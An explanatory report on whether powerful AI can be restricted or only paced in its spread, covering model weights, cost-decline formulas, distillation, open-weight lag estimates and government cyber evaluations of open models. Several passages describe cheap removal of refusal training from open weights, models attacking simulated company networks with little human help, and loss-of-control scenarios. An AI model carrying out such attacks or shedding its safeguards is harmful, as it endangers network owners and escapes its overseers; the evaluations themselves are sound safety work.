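# Restricting or spreading powerful AI when no one can monopolize it

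## What restricting and spreading AI mean

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, make the most capable AI models. Some keep their models on computers they control and sell access. Others publish models for anyone to download, and these tend to match the private ones after a delay, called the lag. Governments and developers therefore have to decide what to do about abilities that could cause great harm in the wrong hands, such as finding security flaws in software or designing a pathogen. They can try to keep those abilities from reaching more holders, a policy called nonproliferation after the treaties on nuclear weapons. Or they can practise managed diffusion, which means accepting that a capability will spread but influencing when it spreads, who gets it first and what defences are ready by then.

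### Weights, training and running a model

A current AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. They set how strongly each of a vast number of simple processing units acts on others, which determines how the model responds to an input. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly. Pre-training, the expensive stage, uses text, images and other data from across the internet. It occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, which usually needs less computing, developers then reward good answers, add specialist skills and train the model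 to refuse harmful requests.

Running the finished model is separate from training it, and far cheaper. The chips use the weights, which don't change, to compute a reply to each request. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do this without the training data, the engineers or the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is why so much of the argument over the spread of AI is about who has the weights. Computing power also matters, because recent models do better on hard questions when they can compute for longer before replying. A holder with a data centre therefore gets more out of the same weights than one with a few chips at home.

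### Closed and open-weight models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through something the developer controls, if they can use it at all. Some closed models are used only inside the company that made them. Others are available to the public through a chat application, or through an interface that lets programmers send requests from their own software. Some developers also let customers train a model further on their own data. Because the developer controls access, it can screen requests, keep records, block a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once.

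Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but that overstates what they get. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, both of which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. However, people can use or misuse a model with the weights alone.

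A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a listing, which deters many casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. If the developer later finds a fault, it can release a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Further training can also remove the refusals added in post-training, and Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing so as minimal. Licences are a weak barrier. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military users allegedly used them anyway.

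Closed models can also spread through theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, though it warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief who kept the weights private would add one holder, whereas publishing them makes them available to everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for treating AI as a matter of national security, suggests that the public release of weights capable of helping someone make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

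### Building, holding and using

"Restricting AI" can mean stopping people from building a model, from holding its weights or from using it. Governments restrict building mainly by controlling sales of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. Developers restrict who holds the weights by not publishing them and by guarding their computers against hackers and disloyal staff. Restrictions on use include checking customers' identities, refusing dangerous requests and monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues want all three kinds of restriction, which they call compute security, information security and AI security.

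Chip controls can slow someone who wants to train a model at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any known model has reached, but they do little about someone who runs a downloaded model. Controls on use depend on the developer hosting the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes how the company disabled two closed models for every customer to comply with a US export directive, which no publisher of open weights could have done. A developer that publishes weights therefore gives up control over who holds the model and how they use it at once, and governments can then restrict only the building of the next model.

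People can also use one model to build another. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, so a competitor who can send a closed model enough questions can transfer part of its ability at lower cost. Any kind of restriction may also cause displacement, in which the targeted development or use moves to other places, actors or models.

### A few holders are not a monopoly

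A monopolist could decide alone whether a capability spreads. When a small group holds the capability, any member can spread it by releasing it, so restriction lasts only as long as the least cautious member is willing to maintain it. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that some researchers had the means to reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It then followed what it called a staged release, publishing versions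 with 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, with time in between to study the effects. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, also replicated it. Some other developers followed OpenAI's example and held back their own large models, so one company's restraint had some effect. In November OpenAI published the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't settle whether the delay helped, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much damage.

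At the end of 2026 a monopoly looks implausible. In the United States alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete at the frontier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the American frontier in July. Amodei wants to keep China behind, but he concedes in the position Anthropic published that month that distillation can bring the Chinese frontier to within a few months of the American one. He also believes that China cannot overtake the United States without American chips, but that would give the United States only a narrow lead, far from a monopoly.

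A government could still try for a monopoly on powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such an attempt to fail, because rivals would see the giant data centre from space and sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. This forecast of how states would behave is untested. Several developers are now at the frontier, but that may not last. Hendrycks and colleagues also say a monopoly might emerge if AI systems took over AI research entirely, because one developer could then improve its AI so fast that rivals could not close a lead of months.

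### Four positions

Supporters of lasting nonproliferation want to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep a record of where each one is. They would also have governments agree to ban releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

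Supporters of temporary delay doubt that such a barrier can last but think a year or two is worth having. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this time an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders can prepare for a capability before it is widely available. On this view, the delay is worth little unless people use it to build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm.

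Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. Buterin (2025), in *Vitalik's new article*, sums it up as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". "Differentiated" refers to his aim of having protective technology advance faster than other technology.

Advocates of open release want developers to keep publishing weights to support competition, customers' independence and outside scrutiny. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which multiple companies signed, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have.

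These positions overlap a good deal on particular measures. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In the same statement, Anthropic backs an end to sales of powerful chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation but considers chip export controls a realistic way to reduce the number of players that can train frontier models. Google and OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed, signed the letter in favour of open weights.

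Although the "acc" in Buterin's d/acc stands for acceleration, he has proposed a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism in hardware that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). That is much more drastic than an export licence. Hendrycks and colleagues, who are at the restrictive end, hold that a technology should spread widely if it favours defenders. They argue for restricting AI because they judge that its offence-defence balance, meaning how far it helps attackers compared with defenders, often favours attackers. Much of the disagreement is over that judgement, which evidence can inform.

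### Three dangers

People who agree about the offence-defence balance can still talk past each other, because they have different disasters in mind.

One danger is misuse by small groups. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, despite limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The fear is that an AI model could supply such a group with the expertise it lacks. This danger depends on whether the group has a model with a fixed capability, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, and not on whether better models exist elsewhere. Toner points out that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, so a policy against misuse has to cover more and more people. Open release, safeguards on closed models, and defences that work whichever model an attacker used all directly affect this danger. Rival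 governments have some reason to cooperate against it, and American and Chinese experts in a dialogue convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University have explored whether they could.

The danger from a rival state depends on its relative strength. A government with better models and more chips might gain a lasting military advantage or repress its own population more thoroughly. Amodei considers it irrelevant to this danger whether a model has open weights. Anthropic has published the view that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A ban on publishing weights would not affect such a model. Chip controls might, because a state that wants to lead has to keep building frontier models, which need the most chips.

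Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It could happen to a well-meaning developer. Open release increases the risk in one respect, because more people could remove a capable system's safeguards and set it loose on purpose. But keeping models in few hands does not eliminate the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that states racing each other would knowingly accept a high risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Toner explicitly excludes this danger from the argument for adaptation buffers, because societies have long experience in adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none in living with machines more capable than people.

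A measure against one of these dangers can make another worse. A government that rushes its developers to stay ahead of a rival may leave them less time for safety work. If it shares its best defensive tools with every country so that terrorists find fewer easy targets, it may also strengthen that rival.

### From GPT-2 to the disputes of 2026

In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2 as an experiment in publication policy, out of concern about fake text. The issue had become international by January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. That August, OpenAI published its first open-weight models since GPT-2. The dispute intensified in the summer of 2026, with the export directive against Anthropic's models in June and then the release of Kimi K3. Amid reports that American officials were considering banning US companies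 from using Chinese open-weight models, the industry published its letter defending open weights on July 24, and Amodei replied three days later. Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. When Willison (2026) described it a few days later in *Open letters about AI development*, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were concerned about how fast frontier AI was advancing, regardless of who held the weights.

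## How a costly AI capability becomes cheap

In 2017, training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000. In 2021 it cost $5. Training the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) use these cases in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* to show how people with much less money than the first developer can later develop the same capability.

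The cost of an AI capability falls gradually as chips do more computing per dollar and better algorithms need less computing for the same result. It can also drop suddenly when a rival learns the first developer's methods, trains on the outputs of that developer's model, or gets the model's weights through theft or open release.

### Cheaper computing and better algorithms

According to a 2023 survey that Pilz and colleagues rely on, the computing power per dollar of chips used for machine learning doubled about every two years. Specialising chips to work with shorter numbers raised performance per dollar by up to another factor of ten. Neural networks still work with some rounding, so a chip can store each number in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 and do more calculations with the same circuitry.

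Algorithms improved faster. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers reduced the computing needed to match AlexNet, an influential early image classifier, by 97.7 percent, a halving about every 15 months. An analysis that extended to 2022 found a halving time of nine months. The gains came from separate inventions, so the decline was less steady than these averages suggest. Residual connections, for example, let signals bypass some of a network's layers, which makes very deep networks much easier to train. Once researchers publish such an invention, other developers can use it on the chips they already own.

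### More holders and a higher frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of better chips or algorithms. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer gets a better model for the same money.

Suppose a model gains some ability, X, once its performance passes a certain level. The company that spends most on training gets X first and may have it to itself for a while. A mid-sized firm that never raises its budget gets X later, and a university group or a hobbyist later still. By the time X has spread to everyone, the biggest spender has other abilities that no one else can afford.

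How much that lead is worth depends on the task. By the early 2000s, programs could recognise handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy, so a leader had little left to gain and smaller developers could catch up. In financial trading, however, a slight speed advantage can be worth a great deal. Misuse of a fixed capability may sometimes be more like digit recognition, in that a better model would add little.

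For simplicity, the model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone shares every gain in efficiency, and that developers can use only what they train themselves. In reality, the largest developers keep raising their budgets, which widens their lead. Some dangerous capabilities also don't start out expensive. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

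Toner distinguishes between frontier and fixed-capability targets for policy. A government has a frontier target if it cares about whatever the best models can do, for instance because it wants to know how close anyone is to human-level AI. It can then watch a few enormous computing clusters, since the best model costs more to train each year. A government has a fixed-capability target if it wants to stop anyone from getting, say, a model that could help a novice engineer smallpox. Such models keep getting cheaper, which Toner compares to a nuclear bomb needing less and less uranium, at lower and lower enrichment. Inspectors would begin with a few enrichment plants and end up checking anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. If the comparison holds, treating chips like enriched uranium, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would work much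 better against a rival state than against terrorists.

### A formula for the decline

The cost of a fixed capability after time t is roughly

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

where C0 is what the first developer paid for training and h is the halving time, the time it takes for the cost to fall by half. The cost is the amount of computing needed multiplied by the price of computing. When both fall, the declines multiply, which means that their rates add:

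1/h = 1/h_hardware + 1/h_algorithms

Suppose the price of computing halves every 24 months and the amount needed halves every 12. Over 24 months the price halves once and the amount halves twice, so the cost halves three times, or once every 8 months. A fall from $1 billion to $1 million takes about ten halvings, since 2^10 is 1,024, or about 80 months. If algorithms instead halve the amount of computing every 4.8 months, the cost halves every 4 months and the same fall takes about 40 months.

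Each further tenfold cut in cost takes the same time, about 27 months in the slower case and 13 in the faster one. The same formula gives the performance effect. After 80 months in the slower case, a developer that still spends $1 billion gets performance that would have cost about $1 trillion at the start.

A halving time of 8 months is a little slow by past standards. The cost of the ImageNet classifier halved about every six months, and the cost of matching GPT-3 halved about every seven, if Mosaic's claim was right. A more recent figure comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, reports that K3 improved scaling efficiency about 2.5-fold over K2, released a year earlier. If that means K3 needed 2.5 times less computing for the same performance, the halving time for algorithms was about nine months. Davidson (2026), in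 *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies. The table shows what each rate would imply if hardware costs kept halving every 24 months.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Halving time, algorithms alone | Halving time, with hardware | Time from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (slower illustration) | 12 months | 8 months | 80 months |
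| 2.5-fold (Kimi K3 over K2) | 9 months | 6.6 months | 66 months |
| 5.7-fold (faster illustration) | 4.8 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 10-fold (rumour) | 3.6 months | 3.1 months | 31 months |

None of these rates is reliable enough to predict when a particular capability will arrive. The hardware figure is from 2023, the K3 figure comes from the model's own developer, and the last row is based on hearsay. But even at the slowest rate listed, a capability that costs a billion dollars would cost a million within seven years.

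### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next.

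In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. They covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

The loss of a company's newest model falls when the company improves its algorithms or puts more computing into training, but only better algorithms make a fixed capability cheaper. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the halving time for algorithms by seven. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for the jump. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once while catching up on computing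 power. If so, much of the acceleration would have come from using up that backlog of research, and it might not last. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

Pre-training loss also doesn't measure abilities that come from post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards its successes. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though the models became far more useful. Better post-training could therefore let a follower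 reach an old capability more cheaply at the same loss.

The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens, and thezvi worries that the published figures may not correct for this. The test sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though thezvi doubts it. Two broad indexes of capability show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. The loss data make a faster decline in cost more plausible, but they don't give a new value for h.

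### If algorithms outpace chips

If algorithms improve much faster than hardware, chip prices matter less. In the 40-month case, hardware contributes only a sixth of the rate of decline. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the fall from $1 billion to $1 million would take 48 months instead of 40. In the 80-month case, it would take 120 months instead of 80. So a government that keeps a rival from buying better chips gains much less time when algorithms are advancing quickly, as long as the rival has the algorithms. It can still limit how many chips the rival has, and therefore the size of the largest model the rival can train.

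Whether rivals have the algorithms depends partly on secrecy. Pilz and colleagues expect that leading developers, which employ many of the best researchers, will find methods they keep to themselves and so widen their lead. Suppose a leader with secret methods halves its costs every 4 months, while everyone else, working from published research, does so every 8 months. After two years the leader's cost has fallen 64-fold and the others' eightfold, so the others pay eight times as much for the same capability.

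A leak could remove most of the leader's algorithmic advantage within weeks. A method may be a page of equations or a few settings that an engineer remembers after changing jobs, whereas chips have to come out of a factory and need a building and a power supply. Fast algorithmic progress therefore makes the leader's advantage larger while its methods stay secret, but also less secure. Some know-how is harder to pass on, because large training runs are difficult engineering and a written description doesn't replace people who have done one.

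Developers also give methods away. Moonshot released K3's weights along with a technical report and three of the software tools used to train it, including one that spreads the work of a very large model across many chips. Within days of K3's debut, Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion weights. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* (2026) treats the two models as a sign that training at this size now has a reusable recipe. Moonshot didn't disclose how many chips it used or for how long, so outsiders can't tell how much following the recipe would cost.

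Small developers may gain less from a new algorithm than large ones do. Davidson explains that many improvements help more in bigger training runs. One is the mixture of experts, a design that divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only a few at a time. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, this design cuts the computing needed by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 operations but by only 1.1 in a run of 10^20. The cost formula, however, uses the same h at every scale. If gains are smaller in smaller runs, a capability gets cheaper quickly while it still needs a large run and more slowly after that, so the last part of the fall to $1 million takes longer than the formula implies.

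### Distillation and copying

A developer can distil a stronger model (the teacher) into its own model (the student). The developer writes or collects many questions in the area it cares about, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. Where it can check an answer, for instance by running code, it discards the wrong ones. It then trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights so that, given the question, the student assigns a higher probability to each successive token of the teacher's answer.

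Training a student model on a teacher model's answers is cheaper because the teacher's developer has already paid for the trial and error. A model that learns hard mathematics through reinforcement learning may fail many times for each success, and each failure uses computing power. The student trains on only the successes. If the answers include the teacher's working, the student can learn the method as well as the result. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also record the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carries more information than the single token it produced.

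The outputs are inexpensive. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, about a third of the price of comparable closed models, according to *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026). A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $15,000 from K3 and perhaps $45,000 from a closed model. Training the student model costs extra, but far less than building a leading system from scratch.

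Distillation has limits. The student needs its own pre-training or an existing open-weight model to start from. It learns mostly what the questions cover, and imitation alone seldom takes it past its teacher. Closed developers can also hide their models' reasoning and block customers who send suspiciously many questions, though with mixed success. Distillation therefore helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it take the lead.

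Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights skips the cost of training it. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive and takes roughly three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Once someone has the weights, the gradual decline that the formula describes no longer matters for that model, and the only remaining cost is running it.

### Training cost and running cost

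K3 has 2.78 trillion weights. It is a mixture of experts with 896 sub-networks and uses 16 of them for each token, so only about 104 billion weights are active at once. This saves a lot of computation but no memory. The next token may use different sub-networks, so all of them must stay in the chips' fast memory.

Training needs the most memory. One copy of K3's weights takes up 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. The training software must also store the adjustment it is calculating for each weight, a running record of earlier adjustments, and the intermediate results of each calculation, which brings the total to tens of terabytes. 华尔街见闻 estimates that about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold one copy of the weights, but that training would take a thousand or more.

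Running K3 requires memory only for the weights and some working space. The published version uses about 4 bits per weight, so it fits into 1.4 terabytes, which 18 chips of the same size could just hold. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for quick responses. 快刀青衣 puts the price of that hardware at more than 17 million yuan (about $2.4 million) and its power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than a household supply can deliver. The headline *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) gives a minimum of 2 million yuan (under $300,000), presumably for a smaller or slower installation.

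The open release of K3 therefore let any government, most large companies and a well-funded criminal group run the model themselves, but not everyone with a laptop. Everyone else can rent it, and 张 lists several cloud companies that supported K3 from the first day. Renters pay only for what they use, but the host can screen their requests, much as the developer of a closed model can.

Running costs also fall over time, partly because chips improve and partly because developers get the same ability into smaller models, often by distillation. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. K3 will not shrink that far, but a later, much smaller model might match it on the tasks a particular attacker needs.

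The number of copies of a model that someone can run also matters. Someone who wants help with one pathogen may need a single copy for a few weeks. A company that wants to search all of its software for flaws, or a state that wants to run thousands of hacking operations at once, needs many copies running together. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest developers could use their greater computing power to run more and faster copies for defence and keep an advantage even over attackers whose models are nearly as good.

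## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

The cost formula only roughly predicts when a capability will reach more developers. Researchers can more easily measure how long open-weight models have taken to match closed ones, because they can give both the same tests and compare release dates. Estimates from 2026 range from two to ten months, with most between four and seven.

### Calculating a lag

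Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag as the time between its release and that of the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 and came out on November 18, 2025, so K2.6 was five months behind it.

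Small differences in score can change the estimated lag a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0, just below K2.6. Epoch's margins of error are several points wide, so the two models may be equally capable, in which case K2.6 was more than eight months behind. The average lag across several models is therefore more reliable than the lag of any one model.

The lag also depends on the date it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurement and uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after the closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model,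 and then it drops at once. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3.

All these figures measure how long it took to close past gaps, not how long the present one will last. On December 3, the best closed model scored 368 on Raschka's index and K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody knows yet when an open-weight model will reach 368.

### General capability

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The method is sensitive enough that a change from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about photos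 of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

Ability can also be measured by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla advocates open-source AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every D months, a lag of L months means they can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as open models can. With Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months gives a factor of 1.74. If the doubling time were three months, the same lag would give a factor of 2.8.

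The lag can therefore stay constant or even shrink while the difference in ability grows. thezvi makes this point in *On Kimi K3* when he writes that "the months are denser now". He guessed that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, whereas Raschka's index puts it 95 days behind.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that no single set of tests can cover several years, because developers soon master any given test. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each. In the second era, which began when OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with it. In the third, the era of models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed GPT-5.2 after six.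 They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and GLM-5.2's six months is well over half of the second era's 8.5.

### Hacking

For misuse, the lag in specific dangerous abilities matters more than the overall lag. Of these abilities, researchers have measured hacking most thoroughly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of open and closed models' hacking ability. The paper covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

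AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The easiest tasks require a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

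AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, because it has fewer of them and because a model can get stuck either for lack of hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

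AISI concluded from both kinds of test that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. Someone who waited five months for V4 Pro could do the same tasks for about a forty-fifth of the price. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

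The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking. But in general ability, CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall.

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, by contrast, came close to the American frontier on general tests but did far worse at hacking when the British and American institutes tested it together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights.

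*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on two tests. One of them, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The model's score depends on how far it gets with each flaw. Crashing the software is an early stage, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target.

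*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on cyberattack tasks and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the strongest American models averaged 76.2 percent. K3 didn't achieve code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

In the other test, The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this one success that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders, didn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a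 route its designers had put there on purpose.

The institutes called these results preliminary because K3's hosting arrangements allowed only a few tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so K3 may have been more useful than the scores suggest to a criminal who could not get round the American models' safeguards.

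K3 soon lost the record among open-weight models to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. GLM-5.3 uses the same pre-trained model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in post-training. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* reports that the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploitation, and that its hacking ability grew faster than the company had expected. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it can build complete exploits without human help. That paper comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, so an open-weight model had the same ability about four months later. The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model (AsiaOne,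 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

On Epoch's separate index of hacking ability, the lag in October was longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as a comparison with "today's" best open-weight model, which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. If so, the lag would have been four to five months when GLM-5.3 was released in August, which is consistent with the time that had passed since Mythos Preview.

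The general lag has since become an even worse guide to hacking ability. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking ability before publishing the model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), so its 64-day lag on Raschka's index is a poor guide to its usefulness to an attacker.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much depends on the choice of test. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) compared it with American models on nine tests in five fields. CAISI treated the models like students and the tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

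p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ))

A model thus has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI fitted θ and δ to all the results, then compared the models' abilities. V4 Pro's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, however, V4 Pro looked about as good as models only two months old.

| Tests given to DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
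|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
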